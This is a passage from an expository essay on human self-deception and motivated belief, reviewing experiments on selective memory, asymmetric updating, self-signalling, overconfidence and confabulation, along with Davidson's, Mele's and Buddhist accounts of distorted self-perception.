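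All of these students knew that they had received some news. A student who allowed for her tendency to forget bad news would have taken not remembering the news as a sign that it was bad, yet the students who had received bad news drifted back towards their earlier beliefs. This is roughly what we would expect from people who treat news they can't remember as news they never received, though Zimmermann points out that the experiments can't measure precisely how aware people are of their own selective forgetting.

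Mood might also explain why people remember good news better than bad, because cheerful people find cheerful things easier to remember and most students are fairly cheerful. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated Zimmermann's experiment but showed people video clips to put them in a good, bad or neutral mood before testing their memory. If mood were the whole explanation, those in a bad mood should have remembered bad news better. They still remembered good news better, and so did people with relatively low spirits in a representative survey of the United States. Prati and Saucet say that this removes a rival explanation but does not prove that people forget because they want to. They also cite earlier meta-analyses in which the pattern disappeared in people with persistently low mood and reversed in people with clinical depression.

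Conlon offers rehearsal as another rival explanation, arguing that it can produce beliefs that only seem motivated, without any strategy behind them. A student might replay a compliment because she enjoys it, and so remember it better, without aiming to protect her self-image. Her wish for pleasant thoughts would still have biased her memory, but if rehearsal is the cause, a warning about a future test might reduce the bias by giving her a reason to rehearse the bad news too. In Maier and Quint's model (*The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, 2025), people also tend to remember whatever resembles the information in front of them. This can strengthen or weaken the preference for good news, and people who put less effort into remembering can more easily exploit such resemblances in their own favour.

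Memory errors of this sort seem to matter outside the laboratory. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied about 230 store managers who competed in quarterly tournaments with a good part of their pay at stake. Although the managers knew how the firm calculated the rankings and received their results regularly, nearly half predicted a better future rank than their record justified. When the researchers paid them to recall an earlier rank correctly, those who had done badly remembered it as more than 30 places better, on average.

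That last figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a manager who came last can only misremember upwards. But since a manager who came first can only misremember downwards, honest mistakes should roughly balance out over the whole firm. Instead, about 56 per cent of the managers remembered a rank that was too good, and 24 per cent one that was too bad. Managers with more favourable memories also made more favourable predictions. They may have taken their memories at face value, or confident managers may have guessed a high rank when they couldn't remember.

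### Giving good news more weight

A person might also remember all the news about herself but give the good news more weight. Eil and Rao tested this, as did Möbius and colleagues (2022). In both experiments, people took an IQ test, estimated their rank, and revised the estimate each time they received a hint about it. They earned more if their estimates were accurate.

Möbius and colleagues gave each person four hints about whether she had scored above or below the median, and each hint had a 75 per cent chance of being right. Someone who starts at even odds of being above the median should move to 3 to 1 after hearing "above", and return to even odds if she then hears "below". Two hints of each kind should therefore leave her where she began. But if she gives bad news half its proper weight, it takes two bad hints to cancel one good one. After two of each, she will be 75 per cent sure that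 she is above the median, even though the evidence is evenly balanced.

In both experiments, people responded to good news roughly as Bayes's rule requires but much too little to bad news. They showed no such asymmetry when the hints concerned a meaningless ranking or a robot's score. Möbius and colleagues found that the inflated beliefs made people more willing to compete in a tournament instead of accepting a fixed rate for their work, which shows that they were not merely boasting to the experimenters.

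Later results have been mixed. Zimmermann gave people the same kind of feedback as Eil and Rao and found only weak signs of asymmetry on the day they received it. *Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2025) compared news about people's own performance with news about money and news that was neither good nor bad. People updated asymmetrically in all three cases, and the asymmetry was no greater when the news was about themselves. The experiment in *Belief updating*, which concerned only money, found no asymmetry. Hutmacher and colleagues also mention that people show a similar bias in abstract learning tasks that have nothing to do with who they are.

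Bénabou and Henkel defend the self-image explanation by noting that the participants in Coutts's study knew they would learn the truth at the end, so there was little point in building up a flattering belief that would last ten minutes. Drobner (2022) supports this, having tested the idea directly and found more asymmetry among people who didn't expect to learn their true rank. However, Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele (2018) had people take three different IQ tests and found that those who updated asymmetrically about one did not reliably do so about the others. Their study therefore found no sign that some people have a stronger need to protect their self-image than others.

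People who accept bad news may also decide it doesn't matter. In a study by Drobner and Goerg (2024), people who received worse hints about their IQ rated IQ as less relevant to success in study and work, but only if they didn't expect to learn the truth. Such a person may judge her IQ rank accurately and still have a distorted view of what it implies about her.

### Acting to convince oneself

If people learn about themselves from their own behaviour, as Bem proposed, they have a reason to behave in ways that will look good to them later. Economists call this self-signalling. It works only if a person partly forgets why she acted, because someone who remembers giving to charity just to feel generous learns nothing flattering from the gift.

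Suppose a town has 50 generous people and 50 selfish ones. All the generous people give to a charity, and so do 20 of the selfish ones, who want to think well of themselves. A year later, everyone remembers whether they gave but not why. If donors take the gift as proof of generosity, 70 people will believe they are generous. If they know that some people give in order to think well of themselves, each donor should put the chance at 50 out of 70, or 71 per cent, and the average belief across the town will be 50 per cent, which is correct. As with forgetting, this behaviour inflates people's beliefs on average only if they fail to account for it.

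People seem willing to give up money to avoid acting against their idea of themselves. In field experiments in Pakistan by Bursztyn and colleagues (2020), between a quarter and a third of the men refused a bonus worth about a fifth of a day's wage because accepting it meant anonymously ticking a box to express gratitude to the American government. In another study, 40 per cent of a sample of German students refused to click on the statement "I support the destruction of the environment", although they understood that the click's only effect would be to send 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Self-signalling would explain these refusals, but so would a dislike of saying things one doesn't mean.

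In an experiment by Dubé, Luo and Fang (2017), a mobile phone company in China sent customers private offers of cinema tickets, some with a promise to give to charity for each ticket sold. Without a donation, bigger discounts sold more tickets. With a moderate donation, sales rose at first and then fell as the discount grew. A customer who pays nearly full price for a charitable ticket can tell herself that she did it for the charity, but a large discount makes that harder to believe. In a follow-up survey, fewer people said they would buy to feel good about themselves when the discount was larger.

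Van der Weele and von Siemens (2020) asked people to make a donation decision and then gave them a bracelet, which some had to wear for two weeks to earn a bonus. The bracelet should have reminded them of their decision, and the prospect of this reminder should have given them a reason to be generous, but they were no more generous than the others. Perhaps a reminder does little if people can reinterpret what it reminds them of. In a second experiment, a push-up contest, people who learned that they had done badly later played down how well push-ups measure fitness.

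Self-signalling also makes it puzzling that some people didn't click the button in Dana, Weber and Kuang's game. Nearly all of them went on to choose selfishly, so they could have worked out that not clicking was itself a bad sign. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions*, show how ignorance can still serve as an excuse. In their model, not looking damages a person's self-image, but less than looking and then taking the extra dollar anyway. A fairly ungenerous person will accept the smaller damage to avoid the risk of having to choose between the dollar and her good opinion of herself. She can do this even if she follows Bayes's rule and knows what not looking implies about her.

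### Why most drivers can think they are better than average

Psychologists have often cited simpler evidence that people flatter themselves. In a 1981 survey, Svenson found that 77 per cent of a group of Swedes thought they drove more safely than the median driver, and 69 per cent thought they drove more skilfully. Only half of a group can be above its median, so it seems obvious that many of them were fooling themselves.

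Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *Overconfidence?*, prove that this doesn't follow. In their example, a third of drivers are highly skilled and never cause an accident. Another third have medium skill and a 2 in 5 chance of causing one in a given period, and the rest have low skill and a 4 in 5 chance. The drivers know all this, but nobody knows which group she is in. After one period, all that a driver has to go on is whether she has caused an accident. With 900 drivers, the results are as follows:

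| Skill | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 0 |
| Medium | 180 | 120 |
| Low | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 540 | 360 |

In a hypothetical population of 900 drivers, 540 have had no accident, and 300 of those 540 are highly skilled. A driver with no accident should therefore put her chance of being in the top third at 5/9, or 56 per cent. Her expected chance of causing an accident in the next period is 2/9, or 22 per cent, while the average for all drivers is 40 per cent. She can reasonably say that she is better than average, and so can the other 539. This means 60 per cent of all drivers can rate themselves above average without reasoning badly. Some of them are wrong, including 60 of the worst drivers, but only because they have been lucky so far.

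Most people do well at easy tasks, so they have grounds for thinking well of themselves. Most people fail at hard tasks and should therefore rate themselves below average, and Benoît and Dubra (2011) note in *Apparent Overconfidence* that surveys tend to find this. A simple wish to think well of oneself doesn't explain why people rate themselves poorly at hard tasks.

Researchers have to ask drivers for more than a rank to detect a real bias. If drivers reason correctly, their estimated chances of being highly skilled must add up to the actual number of highly skilled drivers. In the example, 540 drivers each see a 5/9 chance that they are highly skilled, and 540 × 5/9 = 300, which is the actual number. If each of them put the chance at 80 per cent instead, the total would be 432, and at least some of them would have to be overconfident. Svenson asked only for a rank, so the survey's answers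 can't be checked this way.

Zimmermann asked students for the probability that they were in the top half of their group. Before they received any feedback, their average answer was above 50 per cent. Zimmermann allows that rational updating could explain this, but by Benoît and Dubra's own calculation it couldn't, unless the students were better than the people in their comparison groups or started with a wrong idea of how well others do.

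Benoit, Dubra and Moore, in *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, designed two experiments to avoid the objection. They used easy quizzes and found that people placed themselves higher than any population of rational people who cared only about money could have. The condition about money matters because someone who enjoys betting on herself might bet on her own score without believing she will win.

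Even a proven bias of this sort need not come from a wish to see oneself favourably. Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, shows that people who follow Bayes's rule can remain over- or underconfident for a long time when ability produces results only with effort. Their beliefs about themselves affect how hard they try, which in turn affects how much they learn from the result. A student convinced that she has no talent for mathematics may stop doing the problem sheets. Her next mark will be poor, but she will learn almost nothing about her talent from it, because a gifted student who had stopped working would have done about as badly.

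## Self-deception and mistaken accounts of one's own reasons

In self-deception, people acquire or keep a false belief because they want it to be true, against the evidence they have. The student who stopped doing her problem sheets may be wrong about her talent, but she hasn't deceived herself, because her poor mark fits what she believes. Suppose instead that a shop's till comes up short on four Saturdays, and the same teenage boy was working each time. His mother then finds £200 in his sock drawer, which he can't explain. He took the money, but she tells everyone he would never steal, and she seems to believe it.

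Philosophers have often compared self-deception to one person lying to another, which makes it look impossible for two reasons. The first is called the static puzzle. A liar normally believes the truth, while his victim believes something false, so if the mother is both, she must believe that her son took the money and also that he didn't. The second, the dynamic puzzle, is how she could have got into that state. If she had planned to fool herself, she would have known the plan, and a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

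People can avoid both puzzles if they have enough time. In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) imagines a forgetful prankster called Ike, who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class, knowing that he wasn't. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike never holds both beliefs at once, and he has forgotten the trick by the time it works. But the mother hasn't planted any evidence, and she may have explained away the money in the drawer within seconds of finding it.

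### Davidson's divided mind

In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Davidson (2004) accepted that self-deceivers can hold two opposite beliefs. He thought nobody can believe an obvious contradiction, such as "he took the money and he didn't take it", but that someone can believe each half separately as long as she never puts the two together.

Davidson's example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor is discouraging, but who knows the examiner and has great faith in his own charm. Carlos realises that the evidence as a whole points to failure. This thought is painful, which gives him a motive to believe that he will pass, so he dwells on his charm and pushes the instructor's remarks to the back of his mind until he believes it.

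In Davidson's account, Carlos does this intending to change his belief. He never loses the old belief that he will probably fail, or at least never stops recognising that the evidence favours it. The old belief helps to sustain the new one, because if he forgot that he would probably fail, he would have no reason to keep reassuring himself.

Davidson sees nothing irrational in wanting to avoid pain, or even in trying to acquire a comforting belief. Carlos goes wrong because he breaks his normal rule of believing whatever all his evidence best supports. Davidson suggests that a boundary in Carlos's mind separates this rule from his belief that he will pass. In extreme cases, the unwelcome belief is cut off too, though it can still affect what he does. The boundary need not separate the conscious from the unconscious, and Davidson doesn't claim that anyone could find it by looking inward. He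 calls such boundaries "conceptual aids" for describing irrationality without contradiction.

This solves the static puzzle but explains little about how people deceive themselves. People often fail to connect two things they know. Someone may know that a shop closes on Mondays and that today is Monday, and still walk there. If a friend points this out, she turns back at once. Carlos would probably argue with the friend, and a boundary alone doesn't explain why.

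### Mele's account without a plan

Alfred Mele thinks the comparison with lying created the puzzles. "Deceive" can simply mean causing someone to believe something false. Mele once told his son that some keys were on the desk because he mistakenly thought they were. In this sense, he deceived his son without knowing the truth or intending to deceive him. Mele argues that people usually deceive themselves in much the same way, except that a desire causes the mistake.

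He describes four ways in which a desire can affect how people handle evidence. The table applies them to the mother and to a man who drinks a bottle or two of wine every night and insists he doesn't have a drinking problem.

| Effect of the desire | The mother | The drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing evidence against the belief | The manager must have miscounted the till | He missed work because of a stomach bug |
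| Treating bad evidence as good | A real thief would have hidden the cash better | He can finish a bottle without slurring, so it can't be harming him |
| Paying attention selectively | She thinks about the lost wallet her son once handed in | He thinks about the week in January when he didn't drink |
| Gathering evidence selectively | She asks his grandmother about his character but doesn't ask to see the shop's security footage | He compares himself with a friend who drinks more, and avoids his doctor |

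According to Mele, a person is self-deceived if her belief is false, a motive biased how she treated the evidence, this bias caused the belief, and the evidence she has better supports the opposite. She doesn't need to have believed the truth at any point, so the static puzzle doesn't arise. She also doesn't need a plan to deceive herself. Mele imagines a girl called Beth whose father has died. She likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and avoids remembering how often he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. In time she comes to believe, wrongly, that he loved her most. She chose to look at the photographs for comfort, not to convince herself of this.

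Critics ask why desires bias some beliefs and not others, since people often fail to believe what they badly want to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out Mele's answer, which is that people consider how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. Suppose the mother feels that condemning an innocent son would be four times as bad as trusting a guilty one. To minimise the expected harm, she should treat him as guilty only if she is more than 80 per cent sure, because at 80 per cent the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If she owned the shop and stood to lose it, trusting a thief might be twice as bad as condemning an innocent boy, and she should act once she is more than 33 per cent sure.

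These consequences explain why she would demand more proof in one case than in the other, but they don't by themselves make her wrong. She could think it 70 per cent likely that her son is guilty and still stand by him, as a defence lawyer might. She deceives herself only if the consequences also affect how likely she thinks his guilt is, for example because she stops asking questions as soon as she hears something reassuring.

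The same idea can explain why people sometimes deceive themselves into believing something they don't want to be true. A jealous husband may become convinced on flimsy evidence that his wife is having an affair because he dreads being made a fool of more than he dreads suspecting her unfairly.

### What the mother and the drinker know

Mele's account fits the mother well. She has only indirect evidence, and each piece could have an innocent explanation, so she may never have concluded that her son was guilty. Davidson's account would fit her only if she had first realised that he probably did it.

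Her behaviour might show which is right. Suppose she starts taking her purse upstairs whenever her son is at home. Davidson could say she believes he is a thief, but Mele could reply that she only suspects it. Moving a purse takes little effort, so it makes sense even if she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that he steals. Secretly paying the shop back would be stronger evidence of belief, since few people would do that on a faint suspicion.

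The drinker is a harder case for Mele, because he sees the evidence every night. He also buys his wine in three different shops and takes the empty bottles to a distant recycling bin, so he seems to know that he has the problem he denies. These habits might show only that he knows what his neighbours would think. But suppose he also stops drinking for several days before every blood test, because he expects the results to be bad. Some philosophers would say that he believes he has a problem but is wrong about what he believes, so his error is more about his own mind than about his drinking. Others reply that he isn't deceived about his drinking and just avoids thinking about it.

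He may also be lying to his wife, or his drinking may have damaged his memory, in which case some of his errors have nothing to do with what he wants.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, argue that biased reasoning doesn't explain why self-deceivers are so touchy. They describe a doctoral student who announced at a sherry party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. She had nothing to show for about six years of work, and when a friend said she would never finish, she threw her sherry in his face. Someone comfortably convinced that she would finish would have had no reason to do that. A drinker who deceives himself about how much he drinks might react the same way if his wife counted his glasses.

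Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish a person's deep belief, which drives her actions, from the belief she states and the belief she experiences. She can't observe her deep belief directly, so she takes her own words as evidence of it, much as the donors in the previous section took their gifts as evidence of generosity. Her words may convince her if she doesn't notice why she said them, but if she does, she may keep saying them without feeling any more certain.

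In one experiment, people guessed whether the next Korean character would look male or female, and then classified it. They often changed their earlier classification of a character to match their guess, and did so more when more money was at stake. Changing the classification couldn't make the guess right, but it could make them feel closer to winning. People who did this a moderate amount were the most confident, while those who did it most were less confident, which suggests that self-deception can stop working if people overdo it. Being touchy about a subject doesn't prove that someone knows the truth about it, because, as Mele points out, strongly suspecting the truth can be upsetting too.

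### The cold-water experiment

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tried to produce self-deception in the laboratory. They asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer life. They told some students that people with the healthier type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and told the others the opposite. All the students then exercised briefly and put their arms back in the water.

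Most students' tolerance of cold water changed in whichever direction was supposed to be good news. Changing how long they kept an arm in the water couldn't improve their hearts, so they were in effect cheating on their own medical test. Most also denied trying to change their result. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted it had less confidence in the diagnosis, which makes sense because they knew they had faked the result.

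The two groups heard opposite stories and their results moved in opposite directions, which exercise alone can't explain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that what people hear about a test can change their performance even when they say they didn't try to change it. It is weaker evidence that a wish caused the change. Most students probably assumed they were healthy, so those who heard that healthy people feel the cold less after exercise may have expected to feel it less, and expecting less pain can make pain easier to bear. If that happened, the students were telling the truth when they said they hadn't tried.

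Later experiments support the self-deception explanation, though they don't rule out expectation. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2013), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, found that women changed how much pain they tolerated when it was supposed to predict the quality of their skin, while their ratings of their own effort implied the opposite. The same pattern appeared when people searched for hidden pictures as a supposed test of self-control. In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010), people tracked dots on a screen as a supposed sign of intelligence. They adjusted their speed to get a flattering result only when the feedback was vague. Precise figures may have made the adjustment too obvious to them.

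Quattrone and Tversky made the stronger claim that many of the students believed both that they had tried to change their result and that they hadn't. Mele argues that nothing in the experiment requires this. To behave as they did, the students only had to want good news and know what would count as good news. People can act on a desire without believing they are doing so. Mele's example is Ann, who goes to law school to win her parents' love but sincerely thinks she just wants to be a lawyer.

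Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that to hold out longer than usual, a student must somehow register when she would naturally have stopped. That seems right, but she could register it without believing it. People constantly adjust their balance as they walk, using information about their ankles that they have no beliefs about. The same problem affects a 1979 experiment in which Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some people failed to recognise their own voice but showed the skin response that usually goes with recognising it. Other researchers later found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the skin response may only have meant that the voice was familiar.

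A newer method compares what people believe about themselves with how well they do. *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025) reviews studies in which some people took a test with the answers printed at the end, then predicted their scores on a second test that they knew would have no answers. They predicted higher scores than people who had never had the answers, even when this cost them money. This is a clear error about their own ability, but it need not involve a motive, because people who have just read an answer may think they would have worked it out. A motive does seem to add to the error, since the chance of a certificate for the first test inflated people's predictions further.

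### Wrong reasons without a motive

People can also be wrong about why they did something when they have little to gain from the mistake. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked for their reasons, people work out what would plausibly have caused such a choice. Their answer is right if the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

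In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Their explanations were confabulations, sincere but false. Few of them can have thought of position before they were asked, though they might have felt silly admitting that it had affected them.

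In the stockings study, the real cause was something nobody would think of as a reason. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people notice when they defend a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

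People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those who later said they had suspected something. The rest explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. A woman's earrings can't be the reason for choosing her if the woman actually chosen wasn't wearing any. These explanations were about as confident and detailed as those for real choices. Most people who had missed every swap also said afterwards that they would notice such a trick, so they were wrong about how observant they were too.

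Hall, Johansson and colleagues found similar results with things people know better. In a 2010 supermarket study, 180 shoppers tasted pairs of jams or smelled pairs of teas, then tried their favourite again from a jar that secretly held the other one. They detected no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012, the researchers gave 160 people a survey about moral principles and current controversies, and used a trick sheet of paper to reverse two of the statements they had rated. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

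These people gained nothing from defending one face over another. They may have wanted to seem consistent, or to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, but they could have done both by noticing the swap and saying nothing. A false account of one's reasons is therefore not enough to show self-deception. If the drinker says he opened a second bottle because the first was corked, an investigator would need to know whether he is just as inaccurate about choices he has no motive to misrepresent, such as what to eat for breakfast.

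The experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. When nobody swaps the photographs, a person's explanation may well be true. But if people can't tell a true explanation from an invented one, feeling sure of their reasons is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Interpreting oneself and looking inward

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own thoughts with the same mental system they use to understand other people. This system relies on the senses. In a person's own case, it can also use her inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, so she usually knows her own mind better than anyone else's. But the system has no direct access to her judgements and decisions.

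Suppose a woman hears the words "I'll leave at six" in her head. Carruthers thinks she has to interpret them as a decision, as she would if a friend had said them aloud. She does this so quickly that she seems to know directly what she has decided. The people in the photograph experiment did the same with misleading evidence. They saw that they were holding a photograph of a face, heard someone ask why they had chosen it, and concluded that they had chosen it. Carruthers's view goes further than Bem's theory, in which people rely on such inferences mainly when their inner cues are weak.

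Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich had already defended a different view in *Mindreading* (2003). They propose that people have one mechanism for detecting their current beliefs and desires, and a separate ability to explain what caused their behaviour. Confabulation shows that these explanations are often wrong, but not that people are wrong about what they currently believe and want. A shopper can correctly report that she prefers the right-hand stockings but be mistaken about why. Nisbett and Wilson, too, accepted that people know a good deal about what they currently feel and think.

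Carruthers replies that if people had two ways of knowing their own minds, they should be able to tell which one they were using, but that they can't. The moral survey also seems to support him, because people misreported a view and not just its cause. But they may have lost track of what they had written, or talked themselves into a new view as they argued for it. In either case, they could have been right about what they believed at that moment.

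In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped people go back over the moment of choosing step by step. With this help, people detected 80 per cent of the swaps. The researchers concluded that people can gain access to how they make decisions, although they usually don't. This is good evidence that people retain more about their choices than they normally report. Whether they observed their reasons is less clear, since the interview may only have helped them remember the face they had chosen.

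How far self-deception can go depends on which account is right. If Carruthers is right, a wish can bias what people think they believe just as it biases what they think of others. The mother may take the warm feeling she has when her son comes home as proof that she trusts him. If Nichols and Stich are right, she has a more direct way to find out whether she trusts him, but she could still avoid using it.

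### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

Most of the explanations so far assume that people deceive themselves for their own comfort. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection favoured self-deception because it made people better at deceiving others, an idea he later developed with the psychologist William von Hippel. Liars may give themselves away by sweating or sounding nervous, and they have to keep both the truth and the lie in mind. Someone who believes her own story avoids these problems, and others may forgive her more readily if they find out it was false.

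Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested two parts of this idea in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), in two experiments with 688 people in total. After a demanding mental task, half of the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, everyone privately estimated how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money this way were more overconfident. The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback. Those who happened to get better news became more confident, which made them more persuasive.

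Because chance determined who had a reason to persuade and who got good news, this is strong evidence that each step can happen. Solda, Ke, Page and von Hippel found both effects again in *Strategically delusional* (2020). When participants could look for information about their performance, those who expected to persuade others also searched in ways that brought more flattering feedback.

Preparing to persuade also affects what people believe about the world. In a 2017 study that Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra review, people watched videos of a man to prepare a persuasive text about him. Those with a case to make gathered information that favoured it, came to believe it and were more convincing as a result. Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater a side. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured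 their side, and an hour of hearing both sides didn't undo this. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies.

Results outside such experiments are more mixed. Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda asked 73 students to predict their own and each other's marks. Students who overrated themselves were also overrated by their classmates, but the advantage shrank as they got to know each other. The classmates may not have been persuaded by confidence, since a student who speaks fluently in class might impress both herself and everyone else. In a 2015 study by Gordon Wright and colleagues, people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-deception were less convincing when they lied. This result fits poorly with the theory, although a questionnaire about a general tendency may not predict what people do when they have something to gain.

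The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* sets out several objections. People are poor at detecting lies, so a liar may have little need to fool himself. Someone who didn't care about the truth could also lie calmly while still knowing it. And if self-deceivers still know the truth unconsciously, as von Hippel and Trivers propose, that knowledge might make them nervous anyway. Mele points out that his account avoids this last problem, because a person who never believed the truth has no unconscious knowledge to reveal.

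Even the best experiments can show only that self-deception helps people persuade others now, not that it evolved for that purpose. Neil Van Leeuwen argues that self-deception is a by-product of mental abilities that evolved for other reasons, though it may still have been useful once it existed.

### When overconfidence pays

Overconfidence might also have evolved without any deception. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled two rivals who can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, she gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one wins. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is. Each claims the prize if

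a + k > b + e

where a is her own strength, b is her rival's strength, e is her error in judging her rival, and k is her overconfidence. If k is zero, she sees her own strength accurately. If it is positive, she thinks that she is stronger than she is.

Suppose a woman and her rival will fight over a prize if both claim it. The rival claims it half the time, and the woman has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. If the prize is worth 10 points to her and a fight takes away 3, whether or not she wins, claiming the prize is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 10 − 3) = 5 points on average. If she judged her strength accurately, she would think herself weaker and walk away with nothing. If she were overconfident enough, she would claim the prize and do better. But if a fight took away 15 points, claiming would be worth −1 on average, and she would be better off walking away.

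Johnson and Fowler found that natural selection favours overconfidence when the prize is large enough compared with the harm from fighting. This result depends on uncertainty about who is stronger, because otherwise a weaker person who claimed the prize would always face a rival who knew she could win.

The main objection is that the woman doesn't need a false belief to make the better choice. She could know that she has only a 30 per cent chance of winning and claim the prize anyway, because 5 is more than nothing. She needs overconfidence in the model because there she claims the prize only when she thinks she is stronger. James Marshall and colleagues made this point in 2013, arguing that evolution could just as well produce accurate beliefs and a better rule for acting on them. Accurate beliefs would also serve her better in other decisions.

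Johnson and Fowler could reply that a simple rule with a built-in bias may be easier to evolve than an accurate calculation. They could also draw on Trivers's theory and argue that a false belief could frighten off a rival who would see through a bluff. But their model doesn't include this advantage, because its rivals judge each other's strength and never see each other's confidence.

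## Craving and the sense of self in contemplative traditions

Buddhist teachers say that people wrongly feel they are the lasting owners of their traits and experiences. They consider this mistake more basic than misjudging a single trait, such as overrating one's strength, and they blame it partly on craving (*tanha* in Pali), which means grasping for pleasant experiences and pushing away unpleasant ones. Hindu, Christian and secular writers have also argued that selfish desire distorts how people see the world, but they disagree about what people would see without it.

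Suppose an architect hears her manager praise a colleague's design in a meeting. She had badly wanted that praise for her own design. Buddhist teachers and their modern interpreters might make three claims about her:

1. Craving colours what she perceives. Her colleague's design looks worse to her than it would if she didn't want the praise.
2. Craving helps to produce her sense of being an owner of experience. Because she wants the praise, she feels that the meeting is happening to *her*, someone whom people have overlooked before and may overlook again.
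3. Ending craving would end the distortion. If she stopped craving praise and everything else, she would see the design accurately and would no longer feel that she was a lasting self.

Either of the first two claims can be true without the other, and the third doesn't follow from them, though people often conflate all three. Envy could distort the architect's view of the design even if her sense of self came entirely from her memory. Craving could produce a sense of self without distorting anything, if Descartes was right that there is a self to be aware of. And even if craving caused both distortions, they might remain after the craving ended.

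### The four distortions

In *Perversions*, a short discourse from the Anguttara Nikaya, the Buddha lists four mistakes. People take what changes to be constant, what is stressful to be pleasant, what is not self to be self, and what is unattractive to be attractive. They can make each mistake in their perceptions, thoughts and settled views.

Andrew Olendzki, who prefers the translation "distortions", explains these levels in a note for Access to Insight with the example of someone who mistakes a rope beside a path for a snake. Usually she looks again and corrects herself. If she doesn't, she may start thinking about the snake, and eventually she may be so sure of it that neither looking again nor hearing from other people can change her mind. Her view then affects what she perceives next, so the mistake can sustain itself.

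Mistaking a rope for a snake isn't wishful bias, since hardly anyone wants to find a snake. The Buddha's four mistakes look more like wishful bias, because most people would like things to be lasting, pleasant and attractive. This fits the claim that craving colours perception. But he doesn't mention craving in this discourse, and he says that people correct the mistakes through right view. The mistakes might even come before the craving, because someone who believes that a promotion will make her happy for good has an obvious reason to crave it.

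Some of the four are also easier to check than others. If the architect expects praise to satisfy her permanently, she may find out within a month that she was wrong. It is harder to see how finding a body attractive could be wrong. Buddhist monks have traditionally weakened their lust by contemplating the body's unpleasant parts, such as phlegm and pus. A monk who thinks only of these is as selective as a lover who thinks only of a face. Both may be right, like the ascetic and the dog in Dharmakīrti's graveyard example.

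### From a feeling to someone who feels

A second discourse, *The Ball of Honey*, comes from the Majjhima Nikaya. In it, the monk Mahā Kaccāna explains how an ordinary sensation turns into thoughts that torment people, and the Buddha approves his explanation. Applied to the architect, the steps are as follows:

| Step | What happens in the meeting |
|---|---|
| Contact | The manager's words reach her ears and she hears them |
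| Feeling | They feel unpleasant |
| Perception | She labels them as praise for somebody else |
| Thinking | She wonders why the manager didn't mention her design |
| *Papañca* | She broods on being the sort of person people overlook, remembers last year's meeting and dreads next year's |

*Papañca* has no exact English equivalent. Thanissaro Bhikkhu's translation of the discourse uses "objectification", while *The Honeyball*, another version, uses "mental proliferation". Later Pali commentators defined *papañca* as three kinds of thought: craving, conceit and views. "Conceit" here includes any thought of the form "I am", even a humble one.

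Thanissaro points out that Kaccāna describes the first two steps, contact and feeling, impersonally. A person who acts first appears in the words "What one feels, one perceives", and by the end that person has become the victim of their own thoughts. Thanissaro connects this with another early text, which traces the categories of *papañca* to the thought "I am the thinker".

Kaccāna's account is the best evidence so far that early Buddhists linked craving to the sense of an owner, but it is indirect. He doesn't list craving as a step, so the link depends on what later commentators meant by *papañca*. The change in grammar is also weak evidence, because a verb like "perceives" needs a subject whether or not a sense of self has just appeared.

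The order of the steps also varies between texts. In Kaccāna's account, thinking leads to the categories of *papañca*. In another discourse, the categories lead to thinking, and thinking leads to desire. Thanissaro reads these as parts of a loop. On this reading, the architect's desire for praise could strengthen her sense of self, which would give her more to desire.

*The Ball of Honey* contains a strong version of the third claim. The Buddha says that if a person finds nothing to relish, welcome or hold on to in whatever gives rise to these thoughts, her obsessions with conceit, views and ignorance will end, and so will her quarrels.

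### Khemaka's "I am"

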